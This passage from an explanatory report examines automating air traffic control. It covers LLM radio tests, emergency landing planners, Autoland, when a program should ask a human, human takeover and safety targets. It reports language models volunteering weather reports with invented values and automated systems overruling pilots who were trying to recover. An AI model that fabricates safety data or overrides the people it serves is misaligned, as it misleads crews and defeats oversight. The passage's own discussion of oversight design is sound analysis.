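An early misunderstanding could persist in the same way during an emergency. If the program wrongly records that the crew wants to continue to its destination, every later instruction may be based on that mistake. The program needs to keep checking its record against the aircraft's track and the crew's latest messages. Even a correct history did not prevent every error. After seeing real controllers report wind and air pressure, the models more often volunteered such reports themselves, with invented values. A false wind report could badly mislead a crew landing on one engine.

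Median response times ranged from 0.26 to 1.74 seconds, so the models were fast enough for most radio work. Ghazanfari and colleagues concluded that current models should stay out of the control loop and instead draft routine messages, review recordings or help with training. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have appeared since and may well score higher. Even a higher score would not show whether a model can help an aircraft in distress, because the test flight was routine and the pilot could not object to a bad instruction.

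### Making room for an unpredictable aircraft

Programs that resolve ordinary conflicts usually assume that aircraft perform normally, that pilots have full control and that everyone follows the flight plan. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, point out that an emergency can make all three assumptions false. If the airliner normally climbs at 2,500 feet a minute but now manages only 400, after one minute it will be 2,100 feet lower than a prediction based on normal performance would put it, which is about twice the usual vertical separation minimum.

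The aircraft's route may also change. After an engine failure on take-off, the crew may follow a separate path called an "emergency turn" or "escape routing" (SKYbrary, *Emergency Turn*). AOPA's *Single engine procedures* warns pilots that controllers may expect them to fly a different procedure from the one they need. The crew may also level off to assess the problem, and turns towards the failed engine can be slow.

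The program therefore has to plan around a region instead of a single path. At 160 knots, the airliner could be anywhere within 5.3 nautical miles after two minutes. Adding the 3-mile separation minimum gives a circle more than 16 miles across, which is far too much airspace to empty around Washington. The program could shrink the region by tracking the aircraft and by using the airline's emergency route, if it had a copy. A short statement from the crew, such as "straight ahead to 3,000 feet", would shrink it further.

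The AI controller can move only the other aircraft, and the quickest way to clear them is not always the safest. The second jet should stay on the ground. The third, four miles out, will land in under two minutes, well before the airliner can return. Sending it around would put another aircraft into the airspace where the airliner is struggling to climb. A program that followed a simple rule to clear the runway at once would make the situation worse.

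The runway has to be clear when the aircraft comes in to land. A crew flying on one engine may find it hard to abandon a landing and climb away, so SKYbrary advises controllers to make sure they don't force the crew to do so. The aircraft may also come in fast, run off the end of the runway or block it after stopping. Before the airliner touches down, the program should arrange somewhere else for the flights behind it to land.

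### Neighbours and rescue crews

A slow climb may take the airliner into the next sector at a height the two controllers had not agreed on. The controller there has to move other traffic, perhaps within a minute, and can do so only if they know roughly where the airliner is going. A program could send the same map and message to every affected sector at once, which would be faster than a series of telephone calls. The program would also need confirmation that someone had read the message and was acting on it.

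The airport needs to know the expected runway and landing time, and rescue crews want to know what is wrong and how many people and how much fuel are on board. SKYbrary also tells controllers to keep the strip of ground beside the runway clear, put towing equipment on standby and, if the aircraft is forced down elsewhere, record its last known position and time. Much of this depends on people outside the control room. As the LaGuardia collision showed, the program must also check rescue vehicles' routes against landing clearances.

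### Choosing where to land

An airliner with one working engine usually has a choice of airports. After taking off from Reagan National, the crew might prefer Dulles, which has longer runways, to a quick return. The controller offers the options, with the weather and runway conditions at each airport, and the crew decide.

An aircraft with no engine power has fewer options and much less time. Tekaslan and Atkins designed a planner for this case and tested it on a single-engined Cessna 182 gliding over Washington. It looks for a path that the aircraft can reach and that also keeps away from other traffic:

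1. It divides the airspace below 10,000 feet into 9,000 cells and counts how much traffic passed through each. The counts come from flights to and from Reagan National on the afternoon and evening of 29 January 2025, up to the fatal collision.
2. It ranks six airfields. About half the score depends on how much spare height the aircraft would have on the way there. The rest favours a headwind, a larger runway and an airfield without airline or military traffic.
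3. From the point of failure, it builds a branching set of possible turns and straight glides, extending the most promising branch each time.
4. It compares the result with a simpler path of straight lines and constant turns, and chooses the less risky of the two. A computer can calculate the simpler path in well under a second.

To score a branch, the planner adds up the risk for every second of flight so far:

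risk = 0.5 × traffic + 0.25 × corridor + 0.25 × no-fly zone.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first is the cell's traffic count relative to the busiest cell. The other two are 1 inside a helicopter corridor or no-fly zone and fall to 0 with distance from it. The planner adds an estimate for the rest of the route, including the remaining distance and the traffic ahead. A second version also counts the people living under the path.

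In 1,000 simulated engine failures, the planner always found at least one path. The search and the simpler method both found one in 975 cases. The search's path was less risky in 621 of these and the simpler method's in 95, and the risk was similar in the other 259. The average exposure was equivalent to 3.9 seconds at the maximum risk with the search and 8.1 seconds with the simpler method. In one case, a Cessna lost its engine 4.9 miles west of Reagan National at about 8,300 feet. The simpler method's path crossed the departing traffic and had an exposure of 80 seconds. The search found a path through a gap between the arrivals and departures, with almost no exposure.

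The computing times below are for a laptop planning a path to the best-ranked airfield. The last column shows how often the search beat the simpler method within 3 seconds, roughly the time a Cessna takes to settle into a glide after its engine fails.

| What the planner minimises | Average time | Longest time | Better path within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the air | 2.9 s | 28 s | 62% |
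| Risk in the air and on the ground | 9.0 s | 55 s | 36% |

If the planner also had to try other airfields, the averages rose to 16 and 30 seconds, and the slowest cases took more than four minutes. A gliding aircraft loses height while the computer works, so it is sensible to keep the simple path in reserve.

The planner's main weakness is that it uses past traffic data. It might send a Cessna on a detour around an arrival route that is empty at that moment, or through a usually quiet area where a helicopter is flying. Tekaslan and Atkins plan to add live traffic data and suggest sharing the chosen path with controllers and nearby aircraft. A controller, human or automated, could then move the few aircraft in the way. The tests also assumed a known, steady wind and at least one airfield within gliding range.

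That last assumption often fails just after take-off. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Circuit training* describes an aircraft at that point as "heavy, slow, low and in a nose-high attitude". If a Cessna's engine fails at 500 feet and it glides 9 feet forward for each foot it falls, it will reach the ground in about 30 seconds, after travelling 4,500 feet. The planner begins every final approach a nautical mile from the runway, where the Cessna would need to be about 675 feet up to glide in, so it is already too low. Its pilot will have to land more or less straight ahead, and the controller can do little except keep other aircraft away and tell rescuers where to look.

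### Aircraft that land themselves

Some aircraft can now complete an emergency landing without a pilot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, was on more than 2,500 aircraft by October 2026. They range from piston-engined aeroplanes to small twin-engined jets. *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026) reports that American and European regulators approved Autoland for another type, a single-engined turboprop, in September 2026.

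A passenger or pilot can press a button to start Autoland. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, describes what happens next:

1. Autoland sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code.
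2. It announces its plans on the frequency in use and on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency.
3. It picks an airport within 200 nautical miles, taking account of weather, terrain, fuel and runways.
4. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless high ground is near, and then turns and descends towards the airport.

After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can take back control at any time.

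Controllers can predict the aircraft's path for only 25 seconds, during which it flies less than two miles at 250 knots. After that, it follows its own plan and controllers cannot expect it to obey instructions, so they have to move all the other aircraft.

Other automatic systems behave differently, as IFATCA shows:

| System | When it acts | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault's descent mode | The cabin loses pressure above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on | Turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet |
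| Airbus A350's emergency descent | The crew do not react within 15 seconds of a pressure warning | Descends to about 10,000 feet, or higher over mountains, either straight ahead or about 3 miles to the right of its route |
| Garmin Autoland | Someone presses the button, the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding | Flies straight for 25 seconds, then heads for an airport |

ICAO had no standard for emergency autoland systems or for the message announcing them. IFATCA argues that no controller can be expected to remember every manufacturer's design, and wants all the systems to behave alike. An automated controller would have an advantage because it could store the behaviour of each type, but it would still need to know which system was on board and whether it had really taken over. In September 2024 an object struck a small jet approaching Austin, Texas, and Autoland came on twice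 for 10 seconds, although the pilot was able to land.

### The first real use

On 20 December 2025 a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Its radio message announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

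Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots left Autoland on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know what had caused the pressure loss. They also could not turn off only some of Autoland's functions. Another pilot heard a masked voice report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency and then nothing more. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

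The tower controller assumed that the King Air had no working radio and cleared the way for it. The controller told another pilot to make a full-stop landing and later held traffic because the airport was closed. Without knowing whether anyone could hear, the controller also radioed the King Air the wind and air pressure and cleared it to land on any runway. At least 11 fire and rescue units from two departments responded, judging by the list in Jalopnik's *Autoland Emergency System Sees First Practical Use As Plane Loses Pressurization* (2025). The aircraft landed safely.

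The controller's response worked whether the pilots were unconscious, unable to transmit or simply watching, and the 19 minutes of warning made it much easier. An automated controller should likewise treat "pilot incapacitation" as a report that may be wrong, and choose actions that are safe either way.

Garmin called it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. It was still the only recorded case when Daleo wrote ten months later. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level, and the pilots were ready to take over. The case for Autoland's reliability therefore still depends mostly on certification tests.

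### Incapacitated crews and lost radios

European researchers are studying how controllers would handle an airliner whose only pilot had collapsed. In simulations for the SOLO project, the aircraft kept to an agreed path for seven minutes if it was en route, or three if it was near its destination, before heading for an airport on its own. Controllers therefore had far more time to move other traffic out of the way than the 25 seconds Autoland gives them.

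The aircraft might not detect an obstacle on the runway, so controllers would have to keep the runway empty. In German simulations, the runway closed to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles from landing, and Spanish researchers suggested closing it at 50. At an average of 180 knots, the aircraft would take about 8 or 17 minutes to cover those distances. With a landing every two minutes, the closure would displace four or eight flights.

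The controllers coped well in the simulations, but IFATCA thinks that these were unrealistically perfect and that real workloads would be higher. There was still no agreement on who would be responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others. After its first radio calls, the aircraft would switch to the emergency frequency, which controllers in many sectors do not monitor. The project had not considered letting the aircraft repeat a message when a controller asked it to "say again".

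A crew whose radio has failed is easier to handle, because they can still fly the aircraft and follow published rules. They set the transponder to 7600, and the controller uses the rules to work out which route and height to expect. There is no equivalent procedure for an aircraft whose automation has taken over from the pilot.

If an aircraft stops answering, a program could first check whether the crew can hear. It could ask them to press the transponder's identification button, which highlights the aircraft on the controller's display, or to make a small turn. A response would show that someone was conscious and that the receiver worked, so the program could keep giving instructions and asking for the same signal in reply. No response could mean a dead radio, the wrong frequency or an unconscious crew. The program would then have to keep other traffic clear of both the planned route and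 the airspace the aircraft might enter if nobody was flying it, while trying to reach the crew on the emergency frequency and through the airline and nearby aircraft.

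## Whether there is time to ask a human

A crew flying on one engine can spare a minute for a program to consult a person about which airport to offer, but a crew climbing into another aircraft's path cannot wait that long. In many cases between these two, asking a person would improve the decision but delay it, so designers need a way to weigh the improvement against the delay.

### A rule for asking

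Asking pays if it reduces the chance of error by more than the delay adds to the risk:

p(alone) − p(asked) > r × t.

Here p(alone) is the chance that the program's own choice is wrong, p(asked) is the chance that the choice is wrong after a person has answered, r is the risk that each second of waiting adds, and t is the wait in seconds.

In an invented example, the program errs 5% of the time when it acts alone and 1% of the time after asking a human, and each second of delay adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. Asking removes 4 points of risk and 8 seconds of waiting add them back, so asking helps only if the person answers in under 8 seconds. An answer after 5 seconds cuts the total risk from 5% to 3.5%, while an answer after 20 seconds raises it to 11%.

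*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general rule: a program hands a decision to a person when its own expected loss exceeds the person's plus the loss from asking. Expected loss weights each error by the harm it does, so a needless detour counts for less than a collision. The paper also distinguishes handing over a decision from asking for a missing fact. A person can answer "Is the truck off the runway?" in a few seconds, but has to study the traffic before answering "Where should this aircraft land?" A short factual question may therefore be worth asking even when there is no time to hand over the decision.

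The risk from waiting rarely grows at a steady rate. For two aircraft on crossing paths, waiting adds almost no risk until the "last time to decide", after which the risk rises sharply.

A person may also fail to answer. Suppose the person replies after exactly 5 seconds in 80% of cases and otherwise never replies. If the program waits 5 seconds and then acts on its own judgement, its total risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 2.5% = 4.3%, which is still lower than the 5% risk of acting without asking. If only 60% of questions get a reply, the total risk is 5.1% and the program should not ask.

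Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out the general formula for this plan of asking, waiting until time T and then acting:

value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q(program) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of each party's decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. A program can use these to compare the value of waiting for a reply with the value of other plans, such as acting at once.

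The researchers saw why the waiting time matters when they built assistant programs to arrange meetings for a research group in California. The first version learned which decisions to leave to its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the program decided for itself, and one program then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The final version planned its whole sequence of questions, postponements and decisions in advance.

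### When the program misjudges its own uncertainty

The rule depends on p(alone), which the program has to estimate. Suppose it estimates its error rate at 5% when the true rate is 20%, and an answer would take 12 seconds. It calculates a break-even time of 8 seconds and acts alone, at a risk of 20%. The true break-even time was 38 seconds, and asking would have cut the risk to 7%. Conversely, a program that estimates its error rate at 20% when the true rate is 5% will wait 20 seconds for an answer and more than double the risk.

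An error estimate that is right on average can still mislead. If 90 of 100 decisions are familiar and 10 are strange, a program that errs in 1% of the familiar ones and 41% of the strange ones has an average error rate of 5%. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a program that uses only the average never asks a human, and its risk stays at 5%. A program that can distinguish the two kinds asks only about the strange ones, which lowers its average risk to 1.5%. Most of the benefit of asking therefore comes from recognising unfamiliar situations, which is difficult for detection programs.

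The person's error rate is uncertain too. The 1% might hold for a controller who has been following the traffic, but someone who has just looked up from another task and has five seconds to reply could easily do worse than the program.

### What the theory of asking for help assumes

Several researchers have tried to prove that a program can avoid disaster by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that faces a long series of decisions, any of which could do irreparable harm. The program's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, calculated by multiplying its chances at each step. This standard is demanding, because a program that is 99.99% safe at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 of them.

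They first proved that, in the worst case, a program that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the person it could ask would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where the right action in one group gives no information about the right action in any other. A program that seldom asks has to guess in most groups, and the small risks of its wrong guesses add up.

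They also found that asking works if the person's way of deciding is simple enough for a program to learn in a setting without catastrophes. Both the program's extra risk and its rate of asking can then fall towards zero. Their program mostly follows what it has learned, but asks when the current situation is too different from any in which the person chose the action it is about to take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to programs that must also perform well and whose actions affect the situations they meet later.

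Air traffic control breaks several of the assumptions behind these proofs, above all that help arrives before harm. At each step in the 2025 model, the program observes the situation, decides whether to ask, receives the person's choice of action if it asked, and only then acts, and the situation stays the same until it does. Real aircraft keep moving, so the answer may suit positions they have already left, and sometimes no safe action remains by the time it comes.

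The proofs also assume that the right action in one situation is nearly right in a similar one. Repeating it there may lose at most L × d, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. But two views of an airport may differ only in that one has a truck on the runway, and the correct instructions are then opposites. The guarantee would hold only if the distance measure treated the truck as a very large difference, or if L were so large that the guarantee became weak.

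Finally, the person has to be reliable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that high-stakes applications need someone who is almost always safe to ask, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. A controller interrupted without warning may not meet that standard.

### One person, many questions

Providers would probably want one person to answer questions from several sectors, because a person who served only one program would save little labour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models many programs that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. It shows that a program's own uncertainty is not enough to decide whether it should ask, because its question may delay a more urgent one. No ranking that looks at each task separately always gives the best order.

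Suppose the programs for sectors A and B each send the same human a question at the same moment, and each question takes 15 seconds to answer. Delay adds 0.5 points of risk per second in sector A and 0.1 in sector B. Answering A first adds 7.5 points in A and 3 in B, while answering B first adds 15 points in A and 1.5 in B. B's program may do better not to ask while A's question is waiting, but it can take that question into account only if the programs share information.

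Wang and colleagues found that a program with other work to do can gain by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. Both ideas suit a conflict that software predicts eight minutes ahead. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, their method for coordinating questions reduced the model's penalties, such as those for delay, by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. However, the model assumes that every answer is correct and that each period of delay adds the same penalty to a task, and it includes no event like a collision.

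Waiting times also grow faster than the number of questions. Suppose one person answers questions from ten sectors, and each sector sends one every ten minutes on average, at random times. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the person is busy half the time, and a question waits 15 seconds on average before the person starts on it. If a storm raises the number of questions by 80%, the average wait rises to 135 seconds. Storms affect neighbouring sectors together, so waits would be longest when the programs needed the most help.

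### Taking over from automation

A person who takes over a sector needs to know where every aircraft is, what clearance it has and which pairs are a concern. At an assumed 3 seconds per aircraft, a controller would need 45 seconds to take in 15 aircraft before making any decision. The real time would depend on the display, the traffic and how closely the controller had been watching.

Much of the experimental evidence on taking over from automation is old. The National Research Council reviewed it in 1998 and found that people notice fewer failures when automation is consistently reliable than when they do the task themselves. The effect was greatest when people were doing several tasks at once. People are also less aware of changes that a machine or another person makes than of changes they make themselves, so watching a display of the program's actions does not fully replace taking part.

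In one flight simulation, participants monitored automated engine readings while doing other tasks. In the middle of the session, the experimenters had them do the engine task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. Participants then detected about 66% more malfunctions than before, and the benefit lasted for about 20 minutes. If controllers responded the same way, keeping the benefit would require them to direct traffic by hand for ten minutes in every thirty, which is a third of the working time the automation was meant to save.

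The most realistic of these experiments used experienced controllers and simulated traffic near Amsterdam. The controllers' workload fell when software detected conflicts for them, and fell further when it also suggested solutions. In a second experiment, the suggestions switched on and off as the traffic changed. This reduced workload compared with a fixed arrangement, especially in heavy traffic. The controllers also tended to respond better to occasional faults in the data link, although the National Research Council reported this only as a trend. Other studies found that switching too often made performance worse.

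None of these results shows how many seconds a controller takes to rebuild a mental picture of a sector and give a safe instruction, which is the number the ask-or-act rule depends on. The experiments also measured missed equipment faults, not missed conflicts between aircraft. The review states with confidence that unused skills decay, but describes the size of the loss among controllers as not well known. Anyone planning to rely on a human takeover would have to measure response times, missed conflicts and skill loss with the actual software and traffic.

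More recent evidence comes from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, summarised in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). In some, the automation passed control to the pilots late and abruptly, or the pilots could not tell which system controlled what. Faults also appeared in busy phases of flight, when crews had less time to diagnose them than designers expected. These cases show how a takeover can go wrong but not how often, because a sample of incidents leaves out the takeovers that went well.

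Failures that raise no alarm are the hardest for a human to take over from. The National Research Council described a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed without the crew noticing. The ship drifted off course and ran aground off Nantucket, although other sources of position would have revealed the error. Similarly, a program that can call for help when it detects a problem is unlikely to do so when it has high confidence in a wrong answer.

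### Traffic beyond what a person can manage

If a program can handle twice as many aircraft as a controller, a provider will be tempted to let twice as many into the sector. Even a skilled and alert controller is then no longer a usable fallback. If each pair of aircraft is equally likely to come into conflict, doubling the traffic from 15 aircraft to 30 roughly quadruples the conflicts, because the number of pairs rises from 105 to 435.

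If 15 aircraft produce a conflict every two minutes and the controller needs 45 seconds to deal with each conflict, the controller has more than half the time left for other work. With 30 aircraft, a conflict would arise every 29 seconds, and the controller would fall further behind with each one.

Closing the sector to new traffic helps, but slowly. If each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross, the number in the sector falls from 30 to 15 in about six minutes. Three or four new conflicts would arise in the first two minutes, and the controller would need more than two and a half minutes to handle them. The controller would also need 90 seconds just to look once at all 30 aircraft. Splitting the sector would help if other controllers were ready to take part of it, but the provider would have to pay them to stand by.

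The National Research Council described the same problem with two curves. As automation increases, traffic becomes denser and leaves less time to recover from a failure, while controllers lose awareness and practice and so need more time. Past some point, controllers need more time than they have. The curves were hypothetical, and nobody can locate that point without measurements. A provider could ensure that controllers have enough time by capping traffic at what those on duty can handle without automation, but it would give up much of the extra capacity. Otherwise the fallback has to be another program, different enough not to fail in the same way.

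### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, software used in British air traffic control received an input it could not process and stopped, leaving the work to people. The software extracted the British part of each flight plan and passed it to controllers' workstations, but did not control aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces what happened.

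The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with all the rules. EUROCONTROL's system had added extra waypoints to it, as usual. The British software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

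The primary system treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup protected against broken hardware but could not independently check the primary system's result.

Staff could then enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in busy periods. Controllers kept working from stored data that covered the next four hours.

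| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives and both systems stop |
| 09:06 | The engineer on site first contacts a specialist, who is on call at home |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist reaches the control centre to restart the system |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS and the manufacturer hold their first call |
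| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

Restarting did not help, because the message system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again each time. Automatic processing was down for nearly six hours, and more than four of them had passed before anyone contacted the manufacturer, whose staff understood the fault. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The rule's waiting time t therefore has to include the time it takes to find the right person.

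The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and the review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result. Stopping protected people in the air because controllers had hours of good data and could keep aircraft on the ground. A program that separates aircraft has no such reserve, because the aircraft keep flying towards one another if it stops.

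NATS defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The review panel thought the system should have isolated the plan and carried on. The panel's argument is stronger, because people who can enter 60 plans an hour can easily deal with one. To address NATS's concern, the software could set aside the first few faulty plans and stop only if more followed.

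The panel accepted that full human backup was not worth the cost. NATS calculated that restoring 80% of the capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff and £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this one. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoint names, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and testing did not reveal the gap.

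### Ways to share authority

Besides approval and supervision, designers can have a program give a person a limited time to veto each action, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that the National Research Council used. They can also make authority depend on the time left, or have the program gain time before it prompts a person.

The table applies the earlier invented numbers to these arrangements, for people who answer at three speeds. It assumes that a supervisor who sees instructions as the program sends them reverses three-fifths of the program's errors in time when answering quickly, two-fifths at medium speed and none when slow. In the last row, the program first gives a holding instruction, such as to stop a climb. That instruction carries a 0.5% risk of its own but cuts the danger of waiting to a tenth.

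| Arrangement | Answer in 4 s | Answer in 12 s | Answer in 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 3% | 7% | 21% |
| The program acts and a supervisor can reverse it | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| The program asks only if it expects an answer within 8 s | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| The program gains time, then asks | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| The program acts alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Approval is the worst arrangement in this example unless the person responds quickly. It suits decisions that can wait, such as which airport to offer a flight with a sick passenger. But someone who approves hundreds of good instructions a shift may stop checking them.

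Supervision looks good in the table because the program loses no time, but the result depends on the assumed share of errors that the supervisor reverses. The research on monitoring suggests that this share would fall as the program became more reliable. Reversing an instruction also takes another radio call and may confuse the crew. A short veto period before each instruction would avoid contradictory calls, but a 5-second period would add 2.5 points of risk to every decision, and the program would still issue a wrong instruction if a distracted supervisor failed to respond.

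Shifting authority according to the time left follows the ask-or-act rule most directly. Pham, Ali and colleagues also propose shifting roles in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, but they would move control rapidly to controllers in an emergency, when they consider human intuition most valuable. That is sensible for a fire on board with ten minutes to land, but with 15 seconds left before a collision, it would give the decision to someone who may still be working out which aircraft are involved. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that controllers need to regain awareness before taking control. The time left is therefore a better guide to who should have control than whether the situation is an emergency.

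If the boundary between the controller's decisions and the program's shifts, there may be times when nobody knows who is in charge, as happened to some of the crews in Woods's cases. Designers could reduce this danger by fixing the limits in advance and displaying a countdown. For example, the controller might decide what to do about any conflict more than two minutes away, and the program would act if the controller had not decided by the last safe moment.

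Gaining time first does best at every speed in the table, and Scerri and colleagues included the same idea in their plans as a postponement that carries a penalty. Holding a truck short of a runway or keeping a jet on the ground causes little disruption and removes most of the urgency. The program still has to account for the burden of repeating such steps, or it may behave like the assistant that postponed one meeting almost 50 times. Stopping a climb for a minute is harmless, but stopping it ten times fills the radio frequency and leaves the aircraft low and burning extra fuel. The method also requires a safe holding instruction.

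### Gaining time in advance

Ensuring separation in advance leaves time to ask a human if a problem arises. If every aircraft can follow its current clearance for five minutes without coming too close to another, waiting during that time adds almost no collision risk, so the term r × t in the rule is close to zero. Even a controller who needs a minute to understand the question can then improve the decision. But if two aircraft need a new instruction within 20 seconds to stay safely apart, that controller would answer too late.

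A busy sector can keep aircraft apart for five minutes by putting them at different levels. It cannot keep the space ahead of every flight clear for that long, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles in five minutes. There are 21 levels at 1,000-foot intervals from 20,000 to 40,000 feet, enough in principle for 15 aircraft to have one each, but not for 30. Real traffic has to climb, descend and share levels, but the comparison shows how extra traffic reduces the time available to ask a human, as well as taking up the controller's attention.

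Project Bluebird's Mallard already simulates 15 minutes of traffic without further instructions before it accepts a plan. Designers could base the length of that check on how long a person needs to take over, so that a program rejects any clearance that would not keep the sector safe for that long.

Ensured separation protects only against conflicts between aircraft that follow their clearances. An airliner that loses cabin pressure and dives through other aircraft's levels removes that protection for those below it. A pilot who mishears a clearance and flies to the wrong altitude also removes it for nearby aircraft. Planning ahead makes urgent decisions rarer, but someone will still have to make some.

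### Who should decide in the last seconds

Pham and colleagues want controllers to keep the final say in every decision, partly because people are better at common-sense reasoning and partly so that someone remains accountable. Woods repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a literal-minded machine can take the right action for the situation in its model while the real situation is different. In some of the 18 incidents, automated systems counteracted or overruled pilots who were trying to recover. A controller who can see a truck that the radar has lost should be able to stop a program from clearing a jet to land.

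That argument is convincing when the person has information that the program lacks and enough time to use it. In a radar room with ten seconds left, the controller usually has the same data as the program and has had less time to process them. Keeping the person formally in charge would then neither improve the decision nor make accountability fairer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A controller with three seconds to veto an instruction would be in that position.

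The main argument for letting a program act without asking a human is that waiting for an answer can be more dangerous than acting on an adequate instruction immediately, even if the human's instruction would have been better. Airliners' collision avoidance equipment already works on this principle. Having a single decision-maker also keeps crews from receiving conflicting orders, which contributed to the collision at Überlingen.

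Critics can reply that collision avoidance equipment has only a few manoeuvres to choose from, while a program in charge of a sector could do far more damage with a confident mistake. That is a good reason to limit what the program may do in the last seconds. It could have a short list of instructions, such as "stop climb", "hold position" and "go around", each with conditions that engineers have tested. The list would leave out choices such as which runway a burning aircraft should use, because the crew can judge those better and usually have minutes to decide.

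Controllers would then use most of their authority before a situation becomes urgent. They could decide how much traffic to accept, close a runway that the program treats as open, or take back control of a sector while traffic is light. In an urgent case they could still override the program if they saw something it had missed, but the sector's safety would not depend on their doing so in time.

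## How safe the system must be and what testing can show

Before a provider lets a program act without human approval, it has to decide how often the program may fail and then find out whether the program fails less often than that. European air traffic services have had a numerical target since 2001. The target is too strict to check by running a program and waiting for accidents, so most of the evidence has to come from other methods.

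### The targets

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) allows air traffic management to directly contribute to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents involving commercial aircraft per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. That is one accident in about 65 million flight hours, or roughly one every four years at Europe's 2025 traffic of 11.1 million flights. A flight hour is one aircraft flying for one hour, so a sector with 15 aircraft accumulates 15 flight hours every hour.

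*Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a EUROCONTROL guide, gives ICAO's narrower target for mid-air collisions en route as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour in each dimension. This limit applies separately to collisions after a loss of lengthwise, sideways or vertical spacing. The guide also derives a target from accident data, which comes to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour in its example for 2015. The scale of the target matters more than the exact figure, because EUROCONTROL describes its own 2001 figure as an order of magnitude and EASA has since proposed guidance on how providers should set safety criteria when they change a system.

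None of these targets measures how well a controller helps in an emergency. EUROCONTROL counts a contribution as direct if the accident would not have happened without it. If a program causes a collision by clearing two aircraft to the same level, its contribution is clearly direct. But if an airliner with a fire on board crashes after the program was slow to offer the nearest runway, investigators could reasonably disagree about whether a faster response would have saved it. A program could meet these targets and still be poor at helping crews in distress, so emergency help needs a separate measure.

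### Dividing a target among hazards

The European figure covers the whole of air traffic management, and it does not apply directly to a single hazard such as a lost radio or a frozen radar picture. A provider first lists the hazards and rates the worst credible effect of each on a five-class scale, from an accident down to no effect on safety. It then gives each hazard a share of the target and calculates

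allowed frequency of the hazard = share of the target / chance that the hazard leads to an accident.

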